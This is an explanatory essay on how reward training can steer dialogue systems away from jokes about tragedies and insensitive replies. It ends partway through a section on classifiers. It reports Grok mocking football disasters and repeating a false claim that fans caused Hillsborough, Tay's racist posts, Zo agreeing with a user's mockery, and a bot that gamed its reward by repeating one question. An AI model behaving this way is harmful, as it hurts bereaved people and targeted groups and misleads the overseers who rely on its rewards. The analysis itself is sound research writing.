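# Training Dialogue Systems to Avoid Jokes about Tragedies and Insensitive Replies

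## The problem and how reward trains a dialogue system

A dialogue system is a program that converses in ordinary language. Today's systems, including ChatGPT and Grok, run on large language models. These models first learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. In further training, each trial reply receives a number called the reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce replies that earn higher rewards. Much of the work of making such a system socially acceptable is deciding what should earn reward. Jokes about disasters, the recently dead and people who already receive more than their share of abuse are hard to score because a joke that one listener welcomes can hurt another.

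### Grok and the football disasters

In early March 2026, users of the social network X started asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, for "vulgar" posts about rival football clubs and telling it not to hold back. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes the results. One post was about Liverpool supporters and the 1989 crowd crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, which led to the deaths of 97 fans. An account with Celtic branding asked about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, and got a post blaming the club for the 1971 disaster at its Ibrox stadium. According to Ilsley, in *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X*, another user asked Grok to attack Manchester United supporters and "really try to offend them". Grok responded with a post about the 1958 Munich air crash, which killed 23 people, including eight United players.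 Another user asked for a vulgar roast of Diogo Jota, the Liverpool forward who died with his brother in a car crash in July 2025, and in the request called Jota his brother's killer. Similar prompts drew profane abuse of Islam and Hinduism.

At least two of these posts were false as well as cruel. Grok's Hillsborough post blamed Liverpool supporters for the disaster, as police had at first. The families fought that accusation for decades, and in April 2016 new inquests found that the victims were unlawfully killed and, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* notes, that the fans were not responsible. The Jota post accused a dead man of murdering his brother, a claim that Reason's *Users Made Grok Post Offensive Soccer Jokes* (2026) traces to the wording of the request. A good fact-checker would have caught both errors. It would have had much less to check in the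 Munich post, since the reports describe mockery of the dead and mention no false claim. The day before Harris's report, Elon Musk, who owns X, posted that "only truthful AI is safe". The Hillsborough post failed that standard, but the Munich post suggests that truthfulness is too narrow a test of whether a reply is safe.

Both clubs complained to X. A spokesperson for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible" and pointed out that the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, covers chatbots that let users share content. Reuters' *X probes offensive posts by xAI’s Grok chatbot, Sky News reports* (2026) relayed a Sky News report that X had opened an investigation. Reports differ on how quickly the posts were removed. Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool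 Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* says they were gone the same Sunday, while Goal's *'Sickening'* found some still up, though they may be describing different posts.

Reason, an American libertarian magazine, argued that Grok is merely a tool, that blaming X or Musk for what users prompt makes no sense, and that users should be free to post tasteless things. The argument has some force for the Jota post, where the user supplied the accusation, but less for the Hillsborough post. The Hillsborough request, as Reason reports it, asked for vulgarity about Liverpool fans and two disasters, and Grok added the false claim about who caused one of them. Whoever deserves the blame, a developer still has to decide how the system should respond to such requests.

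Regulators mostly deal with harmful posts after someone has read them. In October 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported that X had met its commitment to review users' reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X removed such content. Training acts earlier, by changing how likely a model is to produce a harmful post.

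### What xAI blamed in July 2025

There is no public account of what went wrong inside the system for the 2026 posts, but there is one for an earlier episode. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and its developer, xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), began removing them, as Burke (2025) reported in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*. Days later the company apologised and explained what had happened in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

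According to xAI, an update late on 7 July had brought a set of discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours. To find the culprits, its engineers ran ablations, which means taking pieces out and watching whether the behaviour changes. They ended up with three lines:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
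- Grok should reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the original post already contains.

xAI ascribed three effects to them. Grok set aside its "core values" in some circumstances so as to make a reply engaging, and so voiced unethical or controversial opinions. It reinforced whatever leaning a user had already brought out in the thread, hate speech included. And the instruction about tone in particular led it to put fidelity to the earlier posts ahead of answering responsibly or declining.

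The company's explanation is believable, but calls for some caution because the company is diagnosing its own failure. Most of us like a funny friend to be frank, sensitive to tone and engaging. The second line even asks for attention to context, but the only context considered was the thread. A friend who matched the tone of any group, including a group of Nazis, would end up saying similar things.

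These were instructions, text that the developer places ahead of the conversation and the model reads afresh every time. Deleting the text ends its influence, which is how xAI could repair the damage within days. A habit learned through reward is instead stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so the developer has to retrain the model to change it.

The training causes of the March 2026 posts are not public. Vurley (2026), in *X investigating after 'offensive Grok posts'*, noted on 8 March that xAI had made no statement. Vibe 107.6's *Elon Musk's X grilled over appalling and offensive Grok posts on Hillsborough* reported that Members of Parliament raised the matter with X's head of global government affairs the next day. Grok generated an explanation for users, that it follows prompts "without added censorship", but this is model output and not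 evidence of how xAI trained it. Training may have rewarded compliance too much, an instruction may have set the tone again, or nobody may have penalised this sort of reply. TechRadar recalls that the company marketed Grok as a system with no sense of propriety, so part of the behaviour may have been close to what the company wanted.

We can't tell from the Grok cases which reward failed, or whether any did. But they raise questions that anyone designing a reward would have to answer, such as whether a request for vulgarity permits mocking the dead, how the system should handle a false premise in the request, and whether to consider people who never joined the thread.

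### Four kinds of failure

People who complain that a chatbot "made an inappropriate joke" may mean any of at least four things. The chatbot may have joked unprompted, produced mockery at a user's request, gone along with mockery the user wrote, or answered lightly when the user was in distress.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways a chatbot can do harm. In the instigator effect, the system itself generates harmful content. In the yea-sayer effect, it responds badly to harmful content from the user, typically by agreeing. In the impostor effect, it gives unsafe advice when safety is at stake.

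The instigator effect is also named after Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours because users had steered it into posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft had prepared safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, but Tay still produced Holocaust denial when a user asked about the Holocaust.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the system has to notice | Nearest effect |
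|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted joke | Nazi references in some of Grok's July 2025 replies that no user had asked for | That the subject or the audience rules the joke out | Instigator |
| Mockery on request | Grok's football posts of March 2026 | That people other than the requester will bear the joke | Instigator, at a user's prompting |
| Agreement with a user's mockery | Microsoft's later chatbot Zo joining in when a user belittled women's problems at work | What the user's message meant | Yea-sayer |
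| Light reply to someone in distress | A quip in answer to news of a death in the family | The state of the person writing | Impostor, in part |

Two cases fit these categories loosely. Mockery on request is partly a yea-sayer effect, most visibly in the Jota post, where Grok adopted the user's accusation as well as the user's tone. A light reply to a mourner is an unusual case of the impostor effect. Dinan and colleagues illustrate that effect with a study of voice assistants, in which a participant told Siri that he was taking an opioid painkiller and asked how many drinks he could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, and he concluded that he could drink until ten. The study rated the potential harm as death. A joke to someone whose brother has just died contains no advice and probably won't lead to a death. It could carry that risk if the person is suicidal, but most grieving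 people are not, and a tester who looked only for dangerous advice would let the joke through.

The four are worth separating chiefly because their remedies differ. Dinan and colleagues report a 2018 experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser in which a simple chatbot, trained on data the researchers had filtered semi-automatically, produced less offensive output but still responded inappropriately when users abused it. The same two researchers put the share of abusive user messages at between 5 and 30 per cent, so systems have to respond to abuse fairly often. These responses are also harder to score than offensive output, because a reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself and whether it is a bad reply depends entirely on the message before it.

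Even the instigator effect can depend on who is listening. In one of the same paper's examples, a chatbot read out a news article announcing that Santa Claus was dead, which is fine for an adult but very upsetting for a five-year-old.

### From predicting words to earning reward

Training a dialogue system starts with pretraining. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. The chatbots of 2021 that Dinan and colleagues surveyed learned this way from sources such as Twitter, Reddit and film subtitles, and today's models learn from far more material. This material contains both condolences and jokes about disasters, and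 next-token prediction includes no measure of which is better.

Usually the developer then continues training on a smaller set of good example conversations. That pulls the model towards the manner of a helpful assistant, though only by imitation, and it gives no direct measure of how bad a bad reply is. Reward supplies one. The developer now treats the model as a policy, a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far, and repeats a short cycle:

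1. Take a conversation, x, from a stock of prompts.
2. Let the policy write one or more replies, y.
3. Give each reply a number, the reward r(x, y).
4. Adjust the weights so that replies scoring better than expected become more probable, and those scoring worse become less so.

Left to run freely, this cycle tends to spoil the model. The policy drifts towards whatever scores highest, however strange it reads, and the scores themselves become unreliable on text unlike any that the scorer was built for. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drift. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

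J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

E is the average over the prompts and the policy's replies to them. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes reply y after conversation x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes the same reply. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the policy behaves exactly like the starting model and grows as the two become less alike. Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and β sets the size of that penalty.

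The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which training approaches without quite reaching:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. The ∝ sign means the results are then rescaled to add up to one.

Suppose a user mentions a death in the family, and the starting model has only two possible replies, a condolence with probability 95 per cent and a joke with probability 5 per cent. If the joke's reward is one point higher than the condolence's, perhaps because jokes get more of a reaction, the joke's probability rises to about 28 per cent with β at 0.5 and about 74 per cent with β at 0.25. If the condolence's reward is one point higher instead, the joke's probability falls to about 0.7 per cent with β at 0.5. A finite reward can make a reply rarer but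 can't rule it out, and at this rate a million such conversations would still produce about 7,000 jokes to bereaved users.

The drift penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, including that model's tendency to joke about disasters. It does not specifically protect people who are grieving, so any tact the objective adds must come from the reward, r.

### Proxies, and who can be hurt

Developers have no function that measures how tactful a reply is in a conversation, so they set the reward using other sources of information, called training signals: a classifier's estimate that a text is abusive, a user's laugh or complaint, a rater's choice between two replies, or a written rule. Each signal is a proxy, something measurable that earns reward in place of the quality developers want. A proxy can work well, but it fails where its score doesn't match that quality. Training tends to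 find these mismatches because a high-scoring reply raises J whether or not it is tactful.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. This can happen without any deliberate deception. If the scorer rewards sympathetic words, a policy may score well by opening every reply with condolences, even when a user wants a joke about his own broken toaster. If the scorer penalizes slurs, a policy may still score well by mocking people in clean language.

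A proxy can leave out the desired quality altogether. Dinan and colleagues observed in 2021 that developers often judged chatbots on how human-like or engaging they were, and that none of the usual methods directly accounted for real-world effects such as safety. A proxy can also use too little information. A reward based only on the reply has to give "I agree with you!" the same score in every conversation, so it cannot detect the yea-sayer effect.

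Designers must also choose whom the reward protects. The word "vulnerable" is common in this area and has two senses. It can describe groups that are frequent targets of prejudice, such as religious or ethnic minorities, or individuals in a fragile state, such as someone newly bereaved or in the middle of a crisis. These senses overlap only partly. Grok's abuse of Islam and Hinduism affected groups that are vulnerable in the first sense. The Hillsborough post affected bereaved families, who are vulnerable in the second sense whether or not football supporters count as a group in need of protection.

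When users objected to the Hillsborough post, Harris reports, Grok replied that hate speech under UK law concerns characteristics such as race and religion, and that "football club fans aren't protected". A chatbot's reply is weak evidence about the law, and the Crown Prosecution Service has been pursuing fans who mock Hillsborough in chants, but a reward could make the same distinction. If a developer penalised only abuse of protected groups, the post would not have lowered the system's score. Nobody in the conversation would have objected either, because the user who asked for the post got what he wanted and the families were not there.

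## What makes a joke about a tragedy or a group inappropriate

A reward meant to represent tact must distinguish jokes that people welcome from jokes that hurt them. A psychological theory of laughter helps explain why a joke about a disaster can amuse one listener and appal another.

### Wrong and harmless at once

McGraw and Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, argued that people find something funny when it seems both wrong and harmless at once. They call this a benign violation. A violation is anything that threatens a person's sense of how the world ought to be, such as a physical attack, a misused word or a breach of morals. It is benign if the person also sees it as acceptable. Tickling, for example, is a mock attack from someone we trust. Most people don't laugh if a threatening stranger tickles them, because the attack doesn't feel safe, and we can't tickle ourselves, because there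 is no attack.

McGraw and Warren tested three conditions that might make a violation seem benign. One moral rule may permit what another forbids, or the person may not care much about the rule being broken. The event may also be psychologically distant because it happened long ago, far away or to a stranger, or never happened.

In one experiment, 66 people on a university campus read short stories, each in a shocking version and an ordinary one. In one story, a dying father tells his son Keith to do whatever he wishes with his remains, and Keith snorts the ashes. Of the participants, 82 per cent thought this was wrong, 38 per cent said they laughed, and 29 per cent did both. When Keith buried the ashes instead, 5 per cent laughed. In a second experiment, a research assistant watched 73 people read one version or the other. Of those who read about the snorting, 32 per cent smiled or laughed,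 compared with 8 per cent of those who read about the burial. People who could see Keith's behaviour as both wrong and all right were more often amused (44 per cent) than people who saw it only one way (13 per cent).

Other experiments changed how harmful the violation was, or compared readers who cared about it to different degrees. When 36 students read about a man's sexual contact with his kitten, 61 per cent were amused if the kitten purred and 28 per cent if it whined, and almost everyone felt disgust either way. A story about a church raffling off a Hummer, a very large car, to its members amused 92 per cent of students who never went to church and 62 per cent of churchgoers, although similar shares of both groups felt disgust. That comparison rests on only 39 people, but it suggests that testing jokes about a religion on people who don't practise it may overestimate how much they will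 amuse people who do.

The people who laughed at Keith and also thought he was wrong are a problem for training, because a developer who took their laughter as approval would misread them. They were judging Keith's behaviour, not the telling of the story, but their reactions show that a person can find something funny and still disapprove of it.

### How far away a tragedy has to be

McGraw, Warren and colleagues (2012), in *Too Close for Comfort, or Too Far to Care?*, suspected that the old saying "humour is tragedy plus time", often credited to Mark Twain, holds for tragedies but not for mishaps. Distance makes a severe event less threatening, so it should make a joke about a tragedy funnier. A mishap poses little threat to begin with, so distance should remove what threat there is and make the joke less funny.

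The researchers first asked 70 online workers to describe something from their own lives that had become either more or less funny over time. The events that had become funnier were more severe on average (3.87 on a seven-point scale) than those that had become less funny (2.52). Four more studies then varied how distant an event was. In the study of distance in time, participants chose which of two events they would find funnier. In the others, they rated humour from 0 to 5.

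| Distance varied | Participants | Severe event | Mild event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday or five years ago | 87 students | Getting hit by a car: 99% chose five years ago | Stubbing a toe: 18% chose five years ago |
| Friend or stranger | 90 students | Accidentally giving $1,880 to charity by text: friend 2.18, stranger 2.65 | Accidentally giving $50: friend 2.69, stranger 2.00 |
| Real or fake photograph | 67 students | A finger poking out of an eye socket: real 1.01, fake 1.50 | A frozen beard: real 2.88, fake 2.22 |
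| Photograph that looks near or far | 350 members of an online panel | The same finger: near 0.57, far 0.90 | The same beard: near 1.71, far 1.33 |

The reversal appears in every row and is hard to explain with most other theories of humour. The evidence is weaker for the severe events, the ones that matter here. The difference between the real and fake finger was not statistically significant, and the difference between the near and far one just missed the usual threshold. No severe event scored above 2.65 out of 5, however distant. A phone bill and a gruesome photograph are also very different from a disaster with named victims.

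*The Rise and Fall of Humor* (2014), by McGraw and his colleagues, measured how people responded over 100 days to jokes about Hurricane Sandy, which struck the north-eastern United States in October 2012. People found the jokes funnier as time passed, up to a peak, and then less funny, which suggests that time does not simply make tragedy funnier. McGraw and his colleagues call the peak a sweet spot, when people are far enough from the tragedy to feel safe but still close enough for it to bother them.

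The curve comes from one storm and averages over people whose losses differed, so it shouldn't be used to set a waiting period after which a chatbot may start joking. Some listeners will never find such jokes funny, however much time passes. Grok mocked the Hillsborough dead nearly 37 years after the crush, which is a distant event to many X users but not to someone who lost a brother there.

### Objections to the theory

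Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, point to two weaknesses in benign violation theory. People sometimes laugh at jokes that don't seem benign to them, and the theory doesn't explain why people disagree about whether a joke is funny. A writer at the blog Mad Art Lab describes laughing hard at a man's story while horrified and offended by it. A defender of the theory could answer that some part of the writer must have found the story harmless, perhaps because it was only talk, but the blogger objects that such an answer is always available. If we stretch "benign" and "violation" far enough, every joke will fit, and the theory won't predict which new ones will work.

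Finding examples that fit a theory is therefore weak evidence for it, and so is a feeling of having understood. In *The Frog Test*, Amir (2016) notes that supporters of rival theories of humour are often very confident, which suggests that introspection is a poor way to choose between them. Experiments provide better evidence. The theory's main rival is the idea that humour comes from incongruity, a mismatch of some kind. In *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not*, Warren and McGraw object that scholars have used "incongruity" to mean surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation, and that incongruity alone doesn't separate what is funny from what isn't. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes an experiment in which participants found a candy toss funnier when it was explained in advance than when it came as a surprise. Lombrozo (2016) reports that other experiments also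 favoured the theory, but she doubts that any single theory will cover everything from slapstick to knock-knock jokes.

For someone designing a reward, disagreement about which jokes are inappropriate is a bigger problem than a theory's failure to explain knock-knock jokes. Kant and Norman attribute much of this disagreement to the different distances the teller and the listener may have from the subject and from each other. They also consider power, citing a survey in which people were more likely to call a sexual joke harassment if it came from a manager than if it came from a co-worker. Their article proposes additions to the theory without testing them, and it covers only jokes meant to amuse the listener. It therefore leaves out people such as the Hillsborough families, who neither told the joke nor asked to hear it.

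### Jokes at a group's expense

Psychologists use the term disparagement humour for jokes that amuse by belittling someone. The definition quoted in *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* covers mockery of individuals, social groups, ideologies and even possessions. Whether people enjoy such humour depends partly on their status relative to the person mocked. *Seeing others suffer and enjoying it?* describes research from the early 1970s that used cartoons in which a parent humiliated a child or the child humiliated the parent, and similar cartoons about teachers and students and about employers and employees. People who ranked below the person mocked found the joke funny, while people of similar standing to that person did not enjoy it.

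A more serious worry is that such jokes change how people treat the group. Ford and Ferguson (2004) proposed one way this might happen, which they called prejudiced norm theory. According to the theory, a joke encourages its audience to stop being serious and critical for a moment. If listeners go along with it, they may come to see prejudice as tolerable in that setting. Those who already dislike the group then feel freer to show it, although the joke didn't create their prejudice.

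Jokes about a group can make people feel free to express prejudice against it, and this effect should be strongest where society's attitudes toward the group are mixed. *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* (McLatchie and Thomae, 2023) cites experiments in which jokes made prejudice against Muslims and gay men more acceptable. Jokes about terrorists and politicians had no such effect, perhaps because people already felt free to dislike them.

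One of the most alarming findings in this research did not hold up when re-examined. In 2013 Thomae and Viki measured hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, in 107 participants. Each participant then read five jokes, of which either four or only one was sexist, followed by five stories of date rape, and rated whether they would have behaved as the man did. Participants who scored high on hostile sexism reported more willingness to do so after the mostly sexist set. However, the evidence was weak. The estimate for this combined effect of sexism and jokes was 0.09, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.18.

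McLatchie and Thomae, who also worked on the original experiment, repeated it twice with 268 and 262 men after publicly registering their plans. The estimates were −0.12 and −0.04, in the opposite direction to the original finding. Pooling all three studies gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, which means the data were about 25 times as probable if the effect didn't exist as if it did. However, the replications didn't check whether participants were paying attention, and participants found even the control jokes fairly sexist, which narrowed the contrast. McLatchie and Thomae conclude that the finding doesn't hold up, but they leave open whether prejudiced norm theory itself is correct.

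Disparaging jokes may still have smaller effects. In *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, Weber, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2025) showed 384 people either a sexist or a non-sexist clip of the comedian Anthony Jeselnik. The sexist clip slightly lowered women's ambitions to lead but did not substantially change benevolent sexism, the patronising view that women need protection. According to research summarised in *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, merely hearing or reading disparaging jokes may not shift people's attitudes, but telling them can strengthen the teller's stereotypes. A user who asks a chatbot for an abusive post and then shares it seems closer to a teller than to a listener, although none of these studies tested that.

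A developer who wants to discourage mockery of vulnerable groups has a sounder argument if it starts with the people being joked about, who may have to read the joke, rather than with the claim that a few jokes make listeners dangerous.

### Jokes from inside a tragedy

Some of the bleakest jokes come from people who are in trouble themselves. Patients name their tumours, mourners joke about the coffin, and ambulance crews trade jokes after a shift that they would never repeat to a patient's family. A rule against joking about death would forbid all of these jokes.

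*When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas* uses the term "dark humour" for jokes that find amusement in sinister subjects such as death and the suffering of victims. In one example, a lawyer asks a coroner whether he checked for a pulse, a heartbeat or breathing before he signed a death certificate, and the coroner keeps saying no. Unlike a mourner's joke, this one is not about a real death.

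McGraw and Warren list grief and physical pain among the things that humour helps people cope with, citing Keltner and Bonanno's 1997 study of laughter and smiling during bereavement. That study was correlational, so it doesn't establish whether laughing helped the mourners or whether mourners who were already coping found it easier to laugh. Either way, a solemn reply to a mourner's joke can make the mourner feel ignored, just as a nurse who makes a grim remark about her night shift and gets a helpline number may reasonably conclude that nobody was listening.

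These jokes seem hard to reconcile with the distance studies, since nobody is closer to a death than the family. Perhaps joking is how they get some distance, or the teller's obvious love for the dead person may make the violation benign. Kant and Norman similarly suggest that listeners may judge a sighted person's joke about blindness differently if they believe the teller has been close to someone blind. If that is right, the teller's licence to joke doesn't extend to other people present. A chatbot can join in with a daughter's joke about her dead father, but it has much less justification for starting one, because it hasn't lost anyone.

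### Unfunny, offensive and harmful

People call jokes inappropriate for different reasons. A joke that is merely unfunny has little effect on the listener. An offensive joke insults or disgusts someone. A harmful joke leaves someone worse off, for example by adding to a mourner's distress or leading others to treat a group with more contempt.

Any of these can occur without the others. In the first of McLatchie and Thomae's replications, participants rated the sexist set about as funny as the control set (3.97 and 3.81 out of 7) but clearly more sexist (5.05 and 3.63). A reward based on funniness would have given the two sets nearly the same score. A churchgoer may take offence at the raffle story but soon forget it. The Hillsborough post could harm the bereaved without offending the user who asked for it.

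A single reward puts every kind of bad joke on one scale, so the developer must decide, explicitly or by default, how many flat jokes are as bad as one that hurts someone in mourning. If the training signal is only a count of complaints or laughs, the people who happen to react make that decision.

### Convention, role and setting

Whether a joke is acceptable also depends on custom. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of the weight of precedent. It defines a sanction as anything a person says or does to convey approval or disapproval, such as a laugh or a wince. In this account, a norm exists when people in a large group conventionally reward a behaviour or punish its opposite. People learn that a joke at a graveside is wrong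 from the silence that follows one, without anyone having to prove it.

Some norms are explicit rules, but others are implicit, meaning that people agree on individual cases but can't state the standard. How close to stand to someone in conversation is one example. The norm for when joking becomes acceptable at a wake also seems to be implicit, which would make tone hard to capture in written rules. Leibo and colleagues also distinguish strangers, among whom general norms apply, from friends and relatives, who develop their own norms through a shared history. A chatbot is a stranger to most users, though some talk to it as they would to a friend.

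Whether a joke is appropriate also depends on the role of whoever tells it. Leibo and colleagues observe that good behaviour for a comedy-writing assistant differs from good behaviour for a customer-service representative. A scriptwriter working on a farce about a botched funeral needs jokes that an airline's booking agent should never make to a passenger flying home to bury her mother. Leibo and colleagues also think that today's language models already understand a good deal of common sense, and that their failures look more like losing track of their role. Grok's football posts don't fit that description very well, because users had just given it the role of a vulgar comedian and it stayed in that role.

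An obvious objection to judging jokes by convention is that the convention may be unjust. In many workplaces and television studios of the twentieth century, jokes about ethnic minorities were conventional. Most people laughed, and those who disapproved often had good reason to hide it. A dialogue system trained to follow those conventions would have told the same jokes.

Leibo and colleagues accept that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour, and give a section to what they call "pathological appropriateness". They also hold that deliberate collective action can change what is appropriate among strangers, though one person acting alone can't. They are wary of developers instead aligning a system with one set of values, because that may mean one group imposing its values on the rest.

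This explains how a minority might win a better norm, but developers have to release chatbots before that happens. If conventions last because of precedent, a chatbot that repeats a customary joke to millions of people does a lot to reinforce the convention, so following custom is not neutral. Developers probably have to deliberately provide some protection for groups too small to enforce a norm themselves.

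### The context a judge would need

To decide whether a joke is fitting, a person would want to know at least the following:

- Who is speaking. A mourner or a member of the group has more latitude than an outsider, and a manager has less than a colleague.
- Who is listening, and how much they care about whatever the joke treats lightly.
- Who the target is. A crack about an unreliable caterer and a crack about the dead man can use nearly the same words.
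- How much time has passed since the event, and how closely it touched the listener.
- Whether anyone invited the humour, by asking for a joke or making one. An invitation covers only the person who gives it.
- Whether the setting is private or public. A reply in a private chat normally reaches one person, whereas a public post can reach the people it mocks.

A dialogue system can often tell from the conversation who a joke targets and whether the user invited it. It is harder to tell whether the listener's personal history would make the joke hurtful, because users rarely mention that history. A person telling a joke at dinner can watch the listeners' faces and stop halfway, but a chatbot usually sends the whole reply before it gets any reaction.

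### The cancelled caterer

For example, suppose a user's father has died and the caterer cancels the day before the funeral. In context 1, the user writes: "Dad's funeral is tomorrow and the caterer has just cancelled. He was late for everything, so I suppose lunch not turning up is a kind of tribute." In context 2, the user writes: "My father's funeral is tomorrow and the caterer has just cancelled. Sixty people are coming and I don't know what to do."

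The system has three possible replies, which differ only in their openings. In each, the system ends by telling the user that a supermarket or delicatessen may still be able to make platters for tomorrow if they phone now, and offers to draft the order.

- Reply A: "I'm so sorry about your dad. That caterer has a remarkable sense of timing."
- Reply B: "Please accept my condolences on the death of your father."
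- Reply C: "Maybe the caterer had met your father."

In context 1, A is better than B because the user has made an affectionate joke about lateness, and A answers it while still acknowledging the death. B is inoffensive in itself, but after a joke it can feel like a reprimand. In context 2, B is better than A. The user hasn't joked and sounds close to panic, so A's remark about timing, which now responds only to the absurdity of the situation, may seem to make light of it. C is wrong in both contexts. In context 1, the user was inviting fondness for the dead man, and C insults him instead.

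C is also arguably the sharpest of the jokes. A stranger who saw it in a screenshot might well laugh, as we would expect from the distance studies. It contains no swearing, slurs or checkable false statements.

In the notation of the training objective, with x₁ and x₂ for the two contexts, the reward should satisfy:

r(x₁, A) > r(x₁, B) > r(x₁, C)

r(x₂, B) > r(x₂, A) > r(x₂, C)

A score based only on the reply can put C last, but it can't place A both above and below B.

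The gaps between the scores matter as well as the order. Giving B instead of A is slightly awkward, whereas giving C could make a terrible day worse. Suppose that in context 1 a developer scores A one point above B and three points above C. With β at 0.5, the best policy under the objective multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by about 7 and its odds of A over C by about 400. If B and C both scored one point below A, training would discourage C, an insult to the dead, no more strongly than B, a stiff condolence.

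The order of A and B is a matter of judgement. Some people joke because they can't bear to be serious yet, and would be grateful for B even in context 1. Few would disagree about C, but raters will disagree about cases like this, and a developer who trains a system on their choices has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

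## Penalising replies that a toxicity classifier flags

A toxicity classifier is one of the easiest training signals to set up, because people have already labelled millions of online comments as abusive or acceptable, and much of this data is public. A developer can train a classifier on it and penalise the replies that the classifier flags, without asking anyone to judge the chatbot's own conversations. This works fairly well against swearing and open insults, but much less well when a reply is cruel without using offensive words, or when words that comfort one mourner would upset another.

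### From labelled comments to a penalty

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) uses a common definition for labelling, in which a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. This definition covers people taking part in the discussion, so a comment that would devastate somebody outside it doesn't have to count as toxic.

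A classifier learns from the labels to estimate, for any new text y, the probability p(y) that a labeller would call it toxic. In the simplest kind, every word has a weight, which is high if the word turns up more often in toxic comments than in others. The classifier adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. The developer then subtracts this probability from the reward:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) − w · p(y)

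Here q stands for whatever else the developer rewards, and w sets how much toxicity counts.

Suppose two replies are otherwise equally good, but the classifier gives one a 90 per cent chance of being toxic and the other 5 per cent. With w at 1 and β at 0.5, the penalty cuts the odds of the first reply against the second by a factor of about 5.5 under the best policy for the training objective. The labelled comments affect the policy only through the reward.

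Saleh and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning to make open-ended chat less toxic. They started with a model trained on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. The model talked to a frozen copy of itself for seven messages at a time, and a classifier estimated the probability that the model's replies were toxic. The higher this probability, the lower the model's reward. The classifier had been trained on 160,000 comments labelled for insults, threats, obscenity and hatred of particular groups.

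To test whether the penalty had an effect, the researchers counted how many replies to 10,000 test messages contained swear words. The number fell from about 150 (1.5 per cent) before training to fewer than 50 afterwards.

The researchers also recruited 100 online workers to chat freely with the bots in two studies. The workers rated each bot's overall quality, fluency and variety, and how well its replies followed from what they had written. One study compared five rewards, each used alone. With the researchers' preferred training method, the bot trained to avoid toxicity scored 12.82 in total, compared with 13.12 for the bot rewarded for not repeating itself and 14.14 for the one rewarded for asking questions. These totals rank the rewards against each other but don't show how much the toxicity penalty improved on no penalty at all. The researchers also didn't ask the workers whether the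 bots were kind.

The same study contains a clear case of reward hacking. Under a simpler training method, the bot rewarded for asking questions learned to repeat a single question. Its total rating fell to 9.80, the lowest of all. Saleh and colleagues thought a toxicity reward would be harder to exploit.

Counting swear words is a reasonable way to check whether a penalty for abuse works, but it does not measure flippancy. The count would include "Oh shit, I'm so sorry", which is a decent thing to text a friend whose father has died, but would miss a joke like "Maybe the caterer had met your father".

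### Why a score for the reply alone must fail

A classifier that scores comments in isolation gives a reply the same score wherever it appears. Let f(y) be any such score for a reply y. In the cancelled caterer example, the light reply A suits the user in context 1, who has joked, and the formal reply B suits the user in context 2, who is close to panic. Scoring the more suitable reply higher requires f(A) > f(B) in context 1 and f(B) > f(A) in context 2. Both cannot hold, so f is wrong in at least one context, and it is wrong in both if it gives A and B the same score.

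Better labels or a bigger model wouldn't help as long as the reply is the classifier's only input.

A wrong reward doesn't necessarily produce a wrong reply, because the starting model does take the conversation into account. Suppose the starting model favours A by three to one in context 1 and B by three to one in context 2, and the developer's reward puts A one point below B. With β at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by about 0.14 in both contexts:

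| | Chance of the light reply before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1, where the user has joked | 75% | 29% |
| Context 2, where the user is close to panic | 25% | 4% |

The penalty has nearly eliminated the joke where it would have hurt, but also removed most of the jokes the user would have liked. Any penalty based on the reply alone involves this sort of tradeoff. If the trained policy still adapts to the user's mood, that comes from the starting model or another part of the reward.

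### Cruelty in clean language

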